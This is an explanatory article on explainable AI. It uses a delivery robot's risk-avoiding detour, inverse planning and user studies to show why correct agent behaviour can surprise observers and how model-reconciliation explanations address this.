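# Explaining agent behaviour that conflicts with human expectations

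## Why can correct behaviour look wrong?

People who watch a robot, a route planner or a game-playing program expect it to act in certain ways, and sometimes it does something else. Surprising behaviour is not necessarily an error. The program may have found a better course of action than the one the person had in mind, or its plan may rest on facts, costs or physical limits that the person does not know about. Explaining such behaviour is a problem in explainable AI, the branch of computer science that tries to make the decisions of automated systems understandable to the people who use or watch them. The problem arises mainly with agents, which are systems that choose one action after another in pursuit of a goal. Some researchers design explanations that correct people's expectations, while others design agents that do what people expect in the first place.

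Correct behaviour by people can also be surprising. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) observe that people ask one another for explanations when behaviour does not fit their model of the other person, even when the behaviour is excellent. For example, a toddler who plays the best move in a chess game baffles the adults watching.

### A robot with three routes

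Suppose a delivery robot has to reach a room on the far side of a building. The direct route takes 4 moves but passes an open staircase, where the robot has a 10% chance of falling. A fall adds a penalty equal to 100 moves, and the robot then gets up and continues. A middle route takes 8 moves and stays further from the stairs, with a 3% chance of the same fall. A third route takes 10 moves with no risk of falling, and its first three moves lead away from the goal.

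Researchers usually describe a problem like this as a Markov decision process. The *state* is everything relevant about the situation at one moment, here mainly the robot's position. The *actions* are what the robot can do in that state. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, such as a one-in-ten chance of a fall when the robot moves past the stairs. Each action or event has a *cost* (or a reward, which is a negative cost). A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the optimal policy is the one with the lowest expected cost. The same scheme fits many other problems, such as golf, where the state includes the ball's position and each stroke has a cost of one.

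The direct route has an expected cost of 4 + 0.10 × 100 = 14, the middle route 8 + 0.03 × 100 = 11, and the detour 10. But somebody who does not know that the robot can fall will count only the moves, so the detour will look like the worst choice.

| Route | Moves | Chance of a fall | Expected cost | Cost to an observer unaware of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | 10% | 14 | 4 |
| Middle | 8 | 3% | 11 | 8 |
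| Detour | 10 | none | 10 | 10 |

The detour is *correct behaviour*, meaning behaviour that is best, or close to best, under the agent's actual task, costs and knowledge. The right-hand column comes from the *observer's model*, which is what the person watching believes about the agent's goal, costs, abilities and surroundings. In that model the detour is the worst of the three options, at two and a half times the cost of the direct route. The direct route is the *foil*, the route the person expected instead of the one the robot took. The observer's ranking follows correctly from the model, but the model lacks one fact.

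### How people read a goal from a path

When observers see an odd route, they try to work out what it is for, a habit that starts in infancy. Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, proposed that one-year-olds interpret actions through a principle of rational action, the assumption that actions achieve goals by the most efficient means available. In the classic demonstration, an animated ball jumps on its way to another ball. Infants interpret the jump as a means of reaching the other ball if a barrier stands between the two, but not if there is no barrier and the jump serves no purpose.

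Csibra and Gergely argue in *Teleological understanding of actions* that infants' expectations about actions can't be reduced to expecting agents to take the shortest path. A path can only be the shortest path *to* something, so the expectation already presupposes a goal. Infants also take other kinds of effort into account. They treat a sequence with fewer steps as more efficient, and they do not necessarily expect an agent to take the shorter way if it means squeezing through a narrow opening. Because they lack detailed knowledge of what particular bodies can do, they rely on geometry and counting instead, which can lead them quite far wrong. According to the review *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, infants of six to eight months looked longer, a standard sign of surprise, at a hand that needlessly moved objects out of the way than at an arm that snaked around an obstacle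 in a way no human arm could.

Infants apply the principle to robots, boxes, balls and flat shapes on a screen as well as to people, though perhaps more easily to familiar agents than to unfamiliar ones. Csibra and Gergely also think that adults normally judge efficiency against the world as it is, and consider an agent's beliefs only when they have good reason to think those beliefs differ from reality. If this is right, the observer in the corridor judges the robot's path by the corridor as the observer sees it, and considers only later, if at all, that the robot might have different information.

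Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the principle into a calculation. Planning runs from a goal to actions. Inverse planning runs the other way, from observed actions to the goal that would best account for them, by Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last term is what the observer believed beforehand. The middle term is the probability that an agent with that goal would act this way. Baker and colleagues assume that such an agent usually picks the lowest-cost option, and that the probability of choosing an option falls exponentially as its cost rises. A parameter β sets how strictly the agent keeps to the lowest-cost option.

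Their model works step by step, but the arithmetic for the three routes is easier if the rule applies to whole routes, with β set to 1, so that the probability of a route is proportional to exp(−cost). An observer who sees costs of 4, 8 and 10 then expects the direct route about 98% of the time, the middle route 1.8% and the detour 0.24%. Suppose the observer is 95% sure that the robot is heading for the room, and gives the remaining 5% to some other goal behind the robot, say a charging point, which would fully predict three moves in that direction. Now the robot makes those three moves. The two hypotheses get these weights:

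- true goal: 0.95 × 0.0024 ≈ 0.0023
- goal behind the robot: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05

The true goal's share of the total is 0.0023 / 0.0523, or about 4%. In three moves, the observer has gone from being nearly certain of the true goal to nearly ruling it out, even though the robot was on the best route the whole time.

With the real costs of 14, 11 and 10, the same calculation gives the detour a probability of 72%, and confidence in the true goal falls only from 95% to 93%. Nearly all of the loss of confidence therefore comes from the missing staircase. The size of the loss also depends on how rational the observer thinks the robot is. With β at 0.5, which describes a less rational agent, confidence falls only to about 44%, while with β at 2 it falls to about 0.01%. A reputation for competence lowers confidence further here, because an observer who believes the robot never wastes a move can explain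 the detour only by assuming a different goal.

A more charitable observer could infer from the detour that something must be wrong with the direct route. Csibra and Gergely report a similar inference in one-year-olds, who see an agent jump on its way to a goal, with part of the scene out of view, and infer that a barrier is hidden there. Whether an observer explains the robot's detour this way depends on what they were prepared to consider. If 5% is moved from the original 95% to the possibility that the robot is heading for the room *and* the short routes are as dangerous as they really are, then after the same three moves, confidence in the true goal is 43% instead of 4%. Almost all of that 43% comes from the possibility of the unseen hazard. Allowing for a little ignorance therefore raises the observer's confidence considerably, and telling them about the stairs raises it more, which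 is the idea behind explaining a plan by correcting the observer's model.

Baker and colleagues tested this in their first experiment. They showed 16 people animations of dots, described as members of an intelligent alien species, moving through a simple maze with three lettered goals and a wall that sometimes had a gap. Each animation paused partway so that participants could rate how likely each goal was. When an alien walked around a wall that had a gap, people gave a much lower rating to the goal the gap led to, since an alien that wanted that goal would have gone through. The same path around a solid wall did not lower that goal's rating in this way.

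The model matched people's ratings best when it allowed goals to change occasionally, with a correlation of 0.97, against 0.82 when it assumed a single fixed goal. A crude rule that looked only at the latest movement reached 0.96, so the high correlation is only weak evidence for the full model. The competing models made similar predictions on most of the 99 animations, and the evidence against the crude rule comes largely from a small set in which the latest steps fitted two goals equally well and only the earlier path distinguished them. In those animations, people favoured the goal that the earlier path supported by nearly two to one.

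In a second experiment, another 16 people saw each path up to a late point, when the destination was usually clear, and then judged what the alien's goal had been earlier. Models with one constant goal predicted these judgments poorly (correlations of 0.57 and 0.58), while the model with changing goals reached 0.95. People who saw an indirect path tended to conclude that the alien had first wanted one thing and then another. Somebody who watches the robot complete its detour may well identify its goal correctly but wrongly conclude that it first set off for the charging point and then changed its mind.

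The experiments support the rule of inference, although the samples were small and came from one university's participant pool. The rule implies that it will mislead people when their picture of the surroundings is incomplete, but the experiments could not test this because participants could see the whole maze.

Some observers see no goal in an agent's behaviour. The infant review cites evidence that infants of 7 to 12 months may not see an action as goal-directed if it is inefficient. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), adults watched robots at successive stages of learning a task, and some said that the robot had no goal.

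### Where the two models differ

Sreedharan and colleagues represent a planning model with five elements: the facts that can be true or false, the actions with their preconditions and effects, the starting state, the goal, and the cost of each action. The robot plans with one such model, but the person has another model of the robot, so a plan can be optimal in the robot's model and wasteful in the person's. A difference in any of the five elements can cause this mismatch. Mismatches can also come from what the agent can sense and how far ahead it plans, which are not separate elements in the list.

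The observer may lack **facts about the world**, and the staircase is a clear example. The agent and observer agree on the goal and costs, and the observer would also choose the detour after learning of the 10% risk, provided they considered a fall as bad as 100 moves.

**Costs and rewards.** An observer who knows both probabilities exactly can still expect the wrong route if they misjudge the cost of a fall. If they think it costs only 50 moves, they get 9 for the direct route, 9.5 for the middle one and 10 for the detour, so they expect the robot to go past the stairs. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the opposite mismatch, where the observer expects a detour and the robot goes straight. Their delivery robot takes two extra steps to avoid mud. A person watching can conclude that mud costs at least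 as much as two steps, but not how much more, and may reasonably expect the robot to avoid mud again when doing so takes four extra steps. The robot instead drives through, because mud costs it only as much as three steps. When a robot weighs more considerations, there are more ways to disagree with it. The delivery robot in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) balances travel time against expected collisions and intrusiveness, so its longer routes will look wasteful to anyone who thinks only of time.

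**Abilities.** Correct behaviour can look wrong when an observer misunderstands what a robot can physically do. In an example from Sreedharan and colleagues, a robot on a grid avoids the straight line to its goal because its arm sticks out and might hit the wall. An observer who pictures the robot as a point on the floor sees a needless detour. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of causal methods in robotics, notes that people find robot plans strange more often when the robot's body differs greatly from a human one, and when the person is not an expert.

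Correct behaviour can look wrong when a robot senses something its user does not. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) gives the example of a person who steps off the kerb without seeing an oncoming car, while the robot beside them does something other than help them cross. The paper uses this case to show that a robot's immediate goals should sometimes diverge from its user's, though to the user this briefly looks like disobedience. The reverse also happens, when the person can see something the robot cannot. People find these differences hard to guess because robots vary so much in what they can perceive and a robot's casing reveals little about the sensors inside. *Do You See what I See?* calls this the perceptual belief problem and describes it as little studied.

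Correct behaviour can look wrong when the agent's planning horizon is longer than the period an observer considers. If someone spends 99 days on dull work to reach a goal on day 100, anyone who watches for a week sees only the dull work. Similarly, the first three moves of the robot's detour make sense only as part of its ten-move plan, so an observer who judges each move by whether it brings the robot closer to the room will rate all three poorly.

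In practice these sources overlap. A robot whose laser scanner detects a wet floor has better senses than the person next to it, and so also has information the person lacks. Distinguishing the sources is still useful because each calls for a different correction. Telling an observer that the stairs are dangerous doesn't help if the observer already knows that but disagrees about how bad a fall would be.

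### From a wrong model to wrong values

An observer can be wrong about what an agent *cares about* in the same way as about where a robot is going, but these errors are harder to undo because the agent's arrival at the goal does not settle them. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for research on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, Steinhardt and Evans examine what happens when this inference rests on a wrong model of the agent. Their observer is a machine and their agent is a human, the reverse of the robot in the corridor, but the same mathematics applies. The learner starts with a prior over reward functions and multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of each observed action under that candidate. If the model misdescribes what the agent can do, what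 it knows or what it is planning, the learner can only adjust the reward to explain the agent's behaviour.

If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew it was closed cannot explain the trip by a wish for coffee, so it infers that they like walking. Similarly, an agent that never takes an option because it is unable to will appear to have a strong aversion to it. In the robot's case, an observer who thinks the stairs are harmless might conclude that the robot likes the back corridor or dislikes the hall.

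Their fullest example is Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. The work takes one unit of effort, finishing late is very slightly worse than finishing early, and a learner has to estimate how much she values having the paper done. A fully rational agent would write it on the first day or never, but Alice writes it on the last possible day. One learner assumes that she is optimal apart from random noise. After six days of delay, it is very confident that the paper is worth less to her than the effort. When she finally writes it, the estimate returns to roughly where it began, because the learner now attributes the whole sequence to noise. A second learner, which allows for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to the present, never becomes confident of the false conclusion. Alice's behaviour is not correct in the sense used here, since procrastinating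 leaves her worse off. But people who watch a robot take a detour can make the same mistakes as the first learner, concluding either that the robot does not care about the goal or that it is erratic.

*I Know What You Meant* (2020) describes a test in which real people demonstrated three tasks to an assistive robot while under physical limitations. When the learning algorithm assumed they could have given any demonstration, the robot learned to copy what they had managed to do. An algorithm that erred towards underestimating their abilities inferred what they wanted more accurately.

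Steinhardt and Evans argue that a wrong model often still predicts well, and the 99 dull days show why. A predictor that assumes the person enjoys dull work is right on 99 days out of 100. A predictor built on the true goal could be right on all 100, but a slight error about how the work leads to the goal can make it less accurate than the first. The difference shows only when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal opens up, the first predictor still predicts dull work. Similarly, an observer who has decided that the robot likes the back corridor will predict its route correctly every day until somebody puts a gate across the stairs. The direct route then costs 4, so the robot takes it and the observer is surprised again.

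Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that closer observation would reveal the difference, since a person who studies for an exam studies differently from one who enjoys reading textbooks. They find this reasonable but reply that models that better capture the underlying mechanism have sometimes predicted less accurately than cruder ones, and they give grammar-based language models as an example. Their reply shows that closer observation can't be relied on, though not that it usually fails. A robot's observer also has an advantage over the observer in their example, because the robot's costs are often written down somewhere.

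### Correct, misdirected or broken

Even so, a surprised observer need not defer to the robot. Surprising behaviour comes in at least three kinds, and the same path can belong to any of them.

In the first kind of case, the agent's behaviour is correct and the observer's model is wrong. The detour is an example if the figures in the table are accurate.

In the second case, the agent pursues its reward function optimally, but the reward function describes the task badly. Suppose that a fall really costs only 10 moves, because the robot is light and the stairs are carpeted, and that an engineer typed 100 by mistake. The true expected costs are then 5, 8.3 and 10, so the direct route is best. The robot still takes the ten-move detour because it correctly optimises for the figure of 100. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) makes the general point by distinguishing whether a robot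 *could* do something from whether it *should* in the eyes of the people affected. Its example is a robot that grips a bag of crisps so firmly that it crushes them, which would count as a success under a reward based only on successful pick-ups.

The third kind is malfunction, where the behaviour serves neither the real task nor the written reward. For example, a motor controller that reverses its commands would also send the robot three moves backwards. *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion* (2026) describes a recent case from commercial robots in which a large language model interprets what the user says and passes commands to the software that moves the body. A user told a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, that its explanation was of no use. The language model misinterpreted the complaint as a request to move one metre to the left, and the robot received a command to walk a distance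 of minus one. No hidden fact about the surroundings would make that the right response. The boundary with the first kind is still blurred, because a robot with a faulty sensor may plan correctly from false readings.

Observers readily suspect a malfunction, and inverse planning partly justifies the suspicion. A robot that picks at random among four directions has a 1 in 64 chance, or 1.6%, of making any given sequence of three moves. The uninformed observer gives a working robot on its way to the room only a 0.24% chance of making the detour, less than a sixth of that, so for this observer the detour is evidence of a fault. In the user study of *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018), participants in some conditions called a robot that planned optimally "efficient" and "logical". In others they compared the optimal robot to "a dysfunctional computer", and one wondered whether the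 robot might be efficient and the human foolish.

Telling correct behaviour from faulty behaviour is a problem in its own right, because an observer can't do it from the path alone. The observer also needs independent knowledge of the task, the real drawbacks of each option and the state of the machine. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* counts doing the correct thing for the wrong internal reasons as a form of misalignment. For example, a robot that took the detour only because it passes a charging point would be on the best route today, but it would go past the stairs if somebody moved the charger there.

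## Why is unexpected behaviour harder to explain than expected behaviour?

Observers rarely ask why the delivery robot took the route they expected. When it takes the detour, the observer has usually formed a theory before asking, for example that the robot is going to the charging point or has broken down. A useful answer has to change that theory as well as supply the missing fact. It also has to address the route the observer expected, which they have probably not mentioned. The true reason may be an event that never happened, such as a fall that the robot avoided by taking the detour. Deciding what to say is also harder in practice, because people in user studies largely agree on what they want to hear about expected behaviour but agree much less about surprising behaviour.

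### An explanation has to displace a belief

Suppose the robot tells two people that the staircase is dangerous. Both think it would give this explanation nine times out of ten if the stairs were dangerous, and one time in ten if they were not, perhaps because of an error in its map. By Bayes' rule, the explanation multiplies the odds of danger by nine. A visitor who had no view either way and started at 50% ends at 90%. A caretaker who has passed the staircase every day for years and started at 5% ends at about 32%, and still thinks the robot is probably wrong. This calculation leaves out anything the two had already inferred from the detour itself. They heard the same explanation and trusted the robot equally, so their conclusions differ only because of what they believed beforehand.

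The caretaker may have formed a second mistaken belief from the robot's first three moves, that the robot is going to recharge. If so, a remark about the stairs will seem irrelevant. The robot has to make clear that it is still going to the room before its reason for avoiding the stairs will make sense.

An explanation of expected behaviour faces neither obstacle. The listener already has a satisfactory account of the direct route, so even a vague explanation does little harm. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024), a typology of failures in explainable AI, notes that explanations have trouble accommodating users' prior beliefs. It adds that machine-learning researchers have mostly studied whether explanations are robust and faithful, while work on users' needs and beliefs has come from other fields, such as the social sciences.

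### The question leaves out the foil

The bank robber Willie Sutton is said to have told a reporter that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. This explains why he chose banks over other places to rob, but the reporter wanted to know why he robbed at all.

The robot can make Sutton's mistake in the corridor by answering a different question from the one the person meant. If someone who expected the direct route asks why it went that way, the robot can answer that the direct route saves six moves but adds 10 to the expected cost through the risk of a fall. Someone who expected the middle route may already have allowed for the danger of the stairs, and would then learn nothing from that answer. They need to hear that the middle route saves two moves but adds 3 to the expected cost through the same risk. Neither comparison helps someone who is asking why the robot is delivering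 to that room at all.

*Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) studied how people infer the unstated foil of a "why" question. Besch and Gerstenberg recruited 200 people online, divided them into four groups and gave every group the same 15 short stories. In one story, Sally opens a window in a hot room that she shares with Frank. One group read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose what the questioner meant: why Sally rather than Frank, why she opened it rather than leaving it shut, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead. The other groups didn't see the question and used the same alternatives to choose what could happen next, what was closest to the actual event, or what could have happened instead.

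Choices of foil correlated most strongly with judgments about what could have happened instead (0.82), followed by closeness to the actual event (0.62) and what people thought could happen next (0.58). In a separate analysis of individual choices, forecasts made before the event predicted the foil worse than an even guess among the three options. Besch and Gerstenberg attribute this to the event itself changing which alternatives seem relevant. In one version of the story, only Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than the window. Before anything happens, a reader might be thinking of either Frank or the air conditioning. Once Sally has opened the window, readers can suppose that she is hot too or wants to do Frank a favour, and what remains to be explained is why she chose the less effective method.

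If this carries over to robots, asking users for their prediction in advance would not be enough to find the foil. An observer who expected the robot to take the direct route might, after seeing it move backward three times, want to know why it is going towards the charging point when its battery is full. But the three kinds of judgment overlapped heavily (forecasts and hindsight correlated at 0.86), so their effects are hard to separate with only 15 stories. A more important limitation for surprising robots is that participants were told to assume that the questioner knew everything they knew. The robot's observer asks because the two know different things, so the robot would have to guess what the observer believes before it could guess the foil.

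Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same stories to four language models, which matters because developers increasingly use such models to answer users' questions about agents. People's hindsight judgments accounted for 67% of the variation in their foil choices. The models' own hindsight judgments accounted for 37% in GPT-5.2, the newest of the four, and 3% in the small model Qwen2.5-7B. These figures measure how closely a model's foil choices follow its own stated expectations, not how often it picks the foil that people would pick.

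### The reason may be something that never happened

The better the robot avoids a danger, the less evidence of that danger people see. The robot takes the detour to avoid a possible fall, and it never falls on that route, so somebody who watches a hundred trips sees no falls. If it took the direct route instead, somebody who watched ten trips would have about a 65% chance of seeing at least one fall. On the middle route, the chance would be about 26%.

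This also runs against the way people usually pick out causes. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Droop et al., 2025) summarises earlier psychological work on two such habits. When people explain an outcome by a chain of events, they tend to choose a direct cause that occurs together with the outcome, such as a drunk driver in a crash. When they imagine a different outcome, they tend to change something a person could have controlled, such as the route the victim took home. An avoided fall fits neither habit well, because nobody has seen it occur together with anything and the robot can't control how dangerous the stairs are.

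Explanations of unexpected behaviour are also harder to check. A user can confirm that a door is closed by looking at it, but can't confirm a robot's one-in-ten risk of falling by looking once at a staircase. Some agents can't even report that risk, because they store only a Q-value for each action. A Q-value is a single number for total expected reward, so it doesn't show the effect of a possible fall separately from everything else that contributes to the total.

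### People disagree about what they want explained

Riveiro and Thill ran two studies on how people's expectations affect the explanations they want. Both used a text classifier, a program that assigns text to categories, so participants judged single outputs rather than a sequence of actions.

Riveiro and Thill (2021), in *That's (not) the output I expected!*, tested a two-part hypothesis about explaining a system's output. When the output matches what the user expected, the system should give a factual explanation, which describes the features of the text that led to the output. When it does not match, the system should give a counterfactual explanation that includes the category the user expected (the foil), which makes it contrastive in the sense used here. They measured how well participants understood the system and performed, how satisfying and complete they found the explanations,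 and whether they felt a need for further interaction. Riveiro (2024), in *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies*, slides from a talk, marks the first part as supported and the second as not supported, so naming the foil was not enough to make an explanation of unexpected output appropriate.

The hypothesis about unexpected output concerned cases where the classifier was wrong. A contrastive explanation can describe how a mistake came about, but it cannot give a good reason for the output because none exists. The result is therefore weak evidence against contrastive explanations of the robot's detour, which has a good reason that the person doesn't know.

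In a follow-up study, *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, Riveiro and Thill (2022) asked people directly what they would like to be told. Participants read scenarios in which a text classifier produced an output, and said which explanation they preferred for each. One group answered a multiple-choice questionnaire and another wrote free text (55 participants, according to Riveiro's slides). Participants agreed fairly clearly when the output matched expectations. Most wanted no explanation, and the rest preferred a factual one.

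When the output did not match expectations, participants agreed less in their multiple-choice answers about which explanation they preferred. Their free-text answers slightly favoured a mechanistic explanation, meaning an account of how the system's internal workings led to the output. The form of the question may have caused part of this difference. The categories on Riveiro's slides are factual, counterfactual, hybrid, "other info" and no explanation. If the questionnaire offered those choices, participants who wanted to know about the system's workings had no obvious option to choose. Riveiro and Thill conclude that results are sensitive to the exact set-up of an experiment, and suggest that this may explain some of the variety in published findings.

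Riveiro now leads XPECT, a project funded by the Swedish Research Council that aims to model users' expectations and fit explanations to them. The project's page at Jönköping University, *How to Tailor Explanations from AI Systems to Users' Expectations*, describes planned case studies with clinicians and teachers. It also says earlier studies demonstrated that people want explanations of unexpected output to address what they were expecting, and not only the system's internal mechanisms. That claim is stronger than the findings of the two studies. In the 2021 study, explanations that contained the expected category did not prove appropriate, and in the 2022 study, the free-text answers leaned towards internal mechanisms.

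The group's clearest later result is about how to deliver an explanation rather than what to include. In *Let Me Explain Why I didn't Take the Action You Wanted!*, Akalin and Riveiro (2025) studied robots that decline a user's request. Riveiro reports in a later set of slides, *Explainable AI*, that participants strongly preferred speech, and that for urgent situations they preferred speech combined with lights, sounds or gestures. The same slides summarise a review by Riveiro and Thill of 95 user studies in explainable AI, which found no common theoretical framework and a lack of experiments in realistic conditions. Several of the project's planned methods directly address the problem of the unspoken foil, including an attempt to predict it from eye movements.

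### Which purposes help

Text classifiers have no goals in any ordinary sense, so results about them may apply only partly to robots and vehicles. Gyevnar and colleagues studied explanations of driving instead. In their first study, 54 people watched 14 short traffic scenarios and explained what one vehicle did. They wrote explanations by purpose ("in order to"), by mechanism ("because this happened first"), and by counterfactual ("if this had been different"). In the second study, another 382 people rated these explanations.

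The raters judged explanations that referred to a purpose to be of significantly better quality than counterfactual ones. How strongly an explanation seemed to refer to a purpose was the best predictor of both its rated quality and trustworthiness. People mentioned mental states equally often whether they believed the vehicle was autonomous or driven by a human.

Gyevnar and colleagues give two reasons to expect this preference for explanations that cite goals. The first is that people readily treat a complex machine as something with goals and beliefs, so these explanations fit how they already think about it. The second is that goals are stable causes. If the usual road is closed, a driver who intends to get home will take another one, so the goal still explains the driver's behaviour, whereas an explanation that cites the usual road no longer applies. The experiment measured the preference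 but did not test these reasons separately.

Counterfactual explanations had done better in some earlier experiments. In one by Celar and Byrne, which Gyevnar and colleagues discuss, an algorithm judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. People found it more satisfying to hear that three drinks would have kept the person under the limit than that five drinks had put them over it. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that such algorithms follow simple rules and the explanations typically describe one alternative. In traffic, however, several vehicles react to one another, so one change could have many different outcomes.

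People who prefer explanations that give a purpose may still want the robot to mention the foil. "I took the detour rather than the stairs so as not to fall" includes both the foil (the stairs) and the purpose (not falling). Giving a purpose also gets around the problem of the unseen event, because people find it natural to say that someone acted *in order to avoid* something that then did not happen.

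People also seem to leave out the alternative when they imagine how a robot would explain its actions. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed 180 people a picture of one of three household robots, ranging from a machine with a single arm to a near-replica of a woman. Each person wrote the explanations they would expect for ten household actions, which gave 1,800 explanations. For all three robots, most explanations referred to mental capacities, mainly perceiving, wanting and thinking, and did so more often for the more human-like robots. Few explanations described the robot choosing between alternatives. In one that did, the robot hung up the washing instead of using the tumble dryer, to save money. But these were ordinary chores, and people might mention alternatives more often for behaviour that puzzles them.

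Citing an agent's purpose doesn't always explain its behaviour. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a robot to load the used cups on the table into the dishwasher. The robot is nearer to the table, but it goes to the dishwasher first because the door is closed and it can't open it with its hands full. Wang and colleagues described six such household scenarios to 33 people from several academic institutions, who rated the usefulness of different explanations from 1 to 5.

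| What the explanation contained | Mean usefulness |
|---|---|
| The specific action | 1.53 |
| The high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key circumstances and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| An extensive list of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| An extensive list of its current intentions | 3.34 |

The low rating for the high-level goal need not contradict the high ratings for purposes in the driving study, because the user in the kitchen gave the order and already knows the goal. Loading the cups is also the purpose of going to the table first, so it cannot explain why the robot opened the door first instead. Opening the door while its hands are free is a purpose that only the surprising action serves. Similarly, the delivery robot does not explain its detour by saying that it is on its way to the room, unless the observer has come to doubt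 that. It has to name a purpose that the detour serves and the foil does not.

### Deciding when to explain

Most people in the 2022 study wanted no explanation of expected output, so a robot that explained everything would often be a nuisance. According to Riveiro's 2024 slides, unnecessary explanations require extra mental effort, give people too much information and waste time. Ideally, a robot would predict which of its actions will surprise the user and explain only those.

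There is some evidence that surprise is the right trigger for an explanation. Participants in the kitchen survey also rated how surprised they were by each action and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point on the five-point surprise scale multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3. By the fitted formula, somebody who was not at all surprised would want an explanation about 42% of the time, and somebody in the middle of the scale about 89%. The analysis used 120 responses from only 33 people, so the estimate is less certain than 120 independent answers would make it. In Penn State research on a made-up dating website, people's wish to know how the system worked depended on whether it met, exceeded or fell short of their expectations, which suggests that the direction of a surprise matters as well as its size.

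Han, Phillips and Yanco (2021), in *The Need for Verbal Robot Explanations*, showed 366 people a video of a robot that could not reach a cup it was supposed to hand over. Depending on the version, the robot did nothing or made gestures such as looking at the cup, pointing or shaking its head. In every version, participants agreed that the robot should explain itself, so gestures did not remove the need for words. They wanted the robot to give a short explanation at the time, similar to what a person would give, and to answer only a few follow-up questions.

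Wang and colleagues turned their survey results into a method for robots with a belief-desire-intention architecture. The programmer gives such a robot a library of plans, each with a trigger, conditions under which it applies, and a list of steps. When a goal comes up, the robot adopts a plan whose conditions match its beliefs about the world, and that plan becomes its intention. A plan can contain smaller plans, so an intention to store a cup may include an intention to open the dishwasher if necessary.

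The method uses separate procedures to decide when to explain and what to say. For each action, the robot keeps a set of actions that the user would expect next. When the robot adopts a plan, it checks each pair of consecutive steps. If the second step is not in the set for the first, the robot marks the second step for explanation and adds it to the set, assuming that the user will expect it from then on. If the sets start empty, the robot explains every new pair of actions once. A programmer can instead fill in pairs that usually go together, such as opening a door and walking through it, and can keep separate sets for different users.

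To build the explanation, the robot collects the conditions of the larger plans that contain its current plan. It then looks forward from the surprising step to the first step that changes one of those conditions, and reports the conditions and the steps up to that point. In the kitchen, the surprising step is going to the dishwasher. The relevant condition is that the dishwasher door is closed, and opening the door changes this, so the robot tells the user that the dishwasher is closed and that it is going there to open it.

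This takes little computation and gives the kind of content that the survey participants preferred. But the model of the user records only which action follows which, not the circumstances. Once the robot has explained why it goes to the dishwasher first, it will not explain the same sequence again, even on a day when the door is already open and the trip makes no sense to the user. The model also marks a step as expected after a single explanation, whether or not the user believed it.

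A deeper limitation is that the method detects that a step will be unexpected but does not represent what the user expected instead, so everyone gets the same explanation for the same step. This works when one visible condition is enough to explain the step, as with the closed door. But the delivery robot chooses its detour by comparing the expected costs of three routes, and a list of the conditions under which it takes the detour would not include that comparison. Wang and colleagues implemented both procedures in a simulated household robot but have not yet tested the resulting explanations with users.

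Another way to handle an unknown foil is to let the user ask follow-up questions. Zhang, Guo and colleagues tried this in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), using a simulated search-and-rescue team in which a medic heals victims and an engineer clears rubble. Their system fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, to imitate the agent's policy. It then passes the tests that apply in the current situation to GPT-4, which writes an explanation and can answer further questions in a chat window.

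Five participants each saw four situations, giving 20 responses. When the agents followed an optimal policy and acted as expected, participants mostly found the chat unhelpful because the first explanation was enough. They found it helpful when the agents explored every room before rescuing anybody or clearing any rubble. That behaviour was both unexpected and suboptimal, so we can't tell whether the chat helped because participants could ask about a surprise or because they could ask about a mistake. In the conversation that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, a user asks why the medic did not consider a victim in a particular room. GPT-4 replies that the medic either lacked the information or left it out of its decision, and that this could be a flaw in how it decides. The questions helped that user find a fault, but a user who asks about the robot's detour would need to learn that the detour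 was not a fault. The 20 responses don't show whether a chat can help with that.

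## How can an agent explain itself by correcting the observer's model?

When a robot's detour puzzles someone, the robot can try to supply the fact the person lacks. But the person's model may differ from the robot's in many ways, most of them unrelated to the detour, so the robot has to choose what to say. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) turned this choice into a search problem. Earlier planning programs mostly justified a plan in terms of their own model, which the paper calls a soliloquy. A soliloquy can help an engineer who knows the program's model well, but someone with a different model may accept every step and still think another plan would have been better. The paper's alternative is *model reconciliation*, which means explaining a plan by correcting the observer's model until the plan looks best in it.

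### The formal problem

Call the robot's model M_R, the observer's model of the robot M_H, and the robot's plan π. C(π, M) is the cost of the plan according to model M, and it is infinite if the plan would not reach the goal in that model. C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in M. The robot needs to explain itself when its plan is optimal in its own model but not in the observer's:

C(π, M_R) = C*(M_R), but C(π, M_H) > C*(M_H)

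An explanation is a set of updates to the observer's model. Each update adds something from the robot's model that the observer's model lacks, or removes something that the robot's model contradicts. If M′ is the observer's model after the updates, the explanation is *complete* when

C(π, M′) = C*(M′)

The 2017 definition also allows partial explanations, which only narrow the gap between the plan's cost and the lowest cost. The later book by Sreedharan and colleagues requires explanations to close it.

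A robot that gives a complete explanation doesn't need to guess the unspoken foil, the route the person had in mind, because after the updates no route in the person's model is better than the robot's. However, the robot may say more than necessary to someone who was thinking of only one alternative.

The updates have to be true, but only according to the robot's model. If that model contains an error, the robot will pass the error on.

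### Three unknown facts

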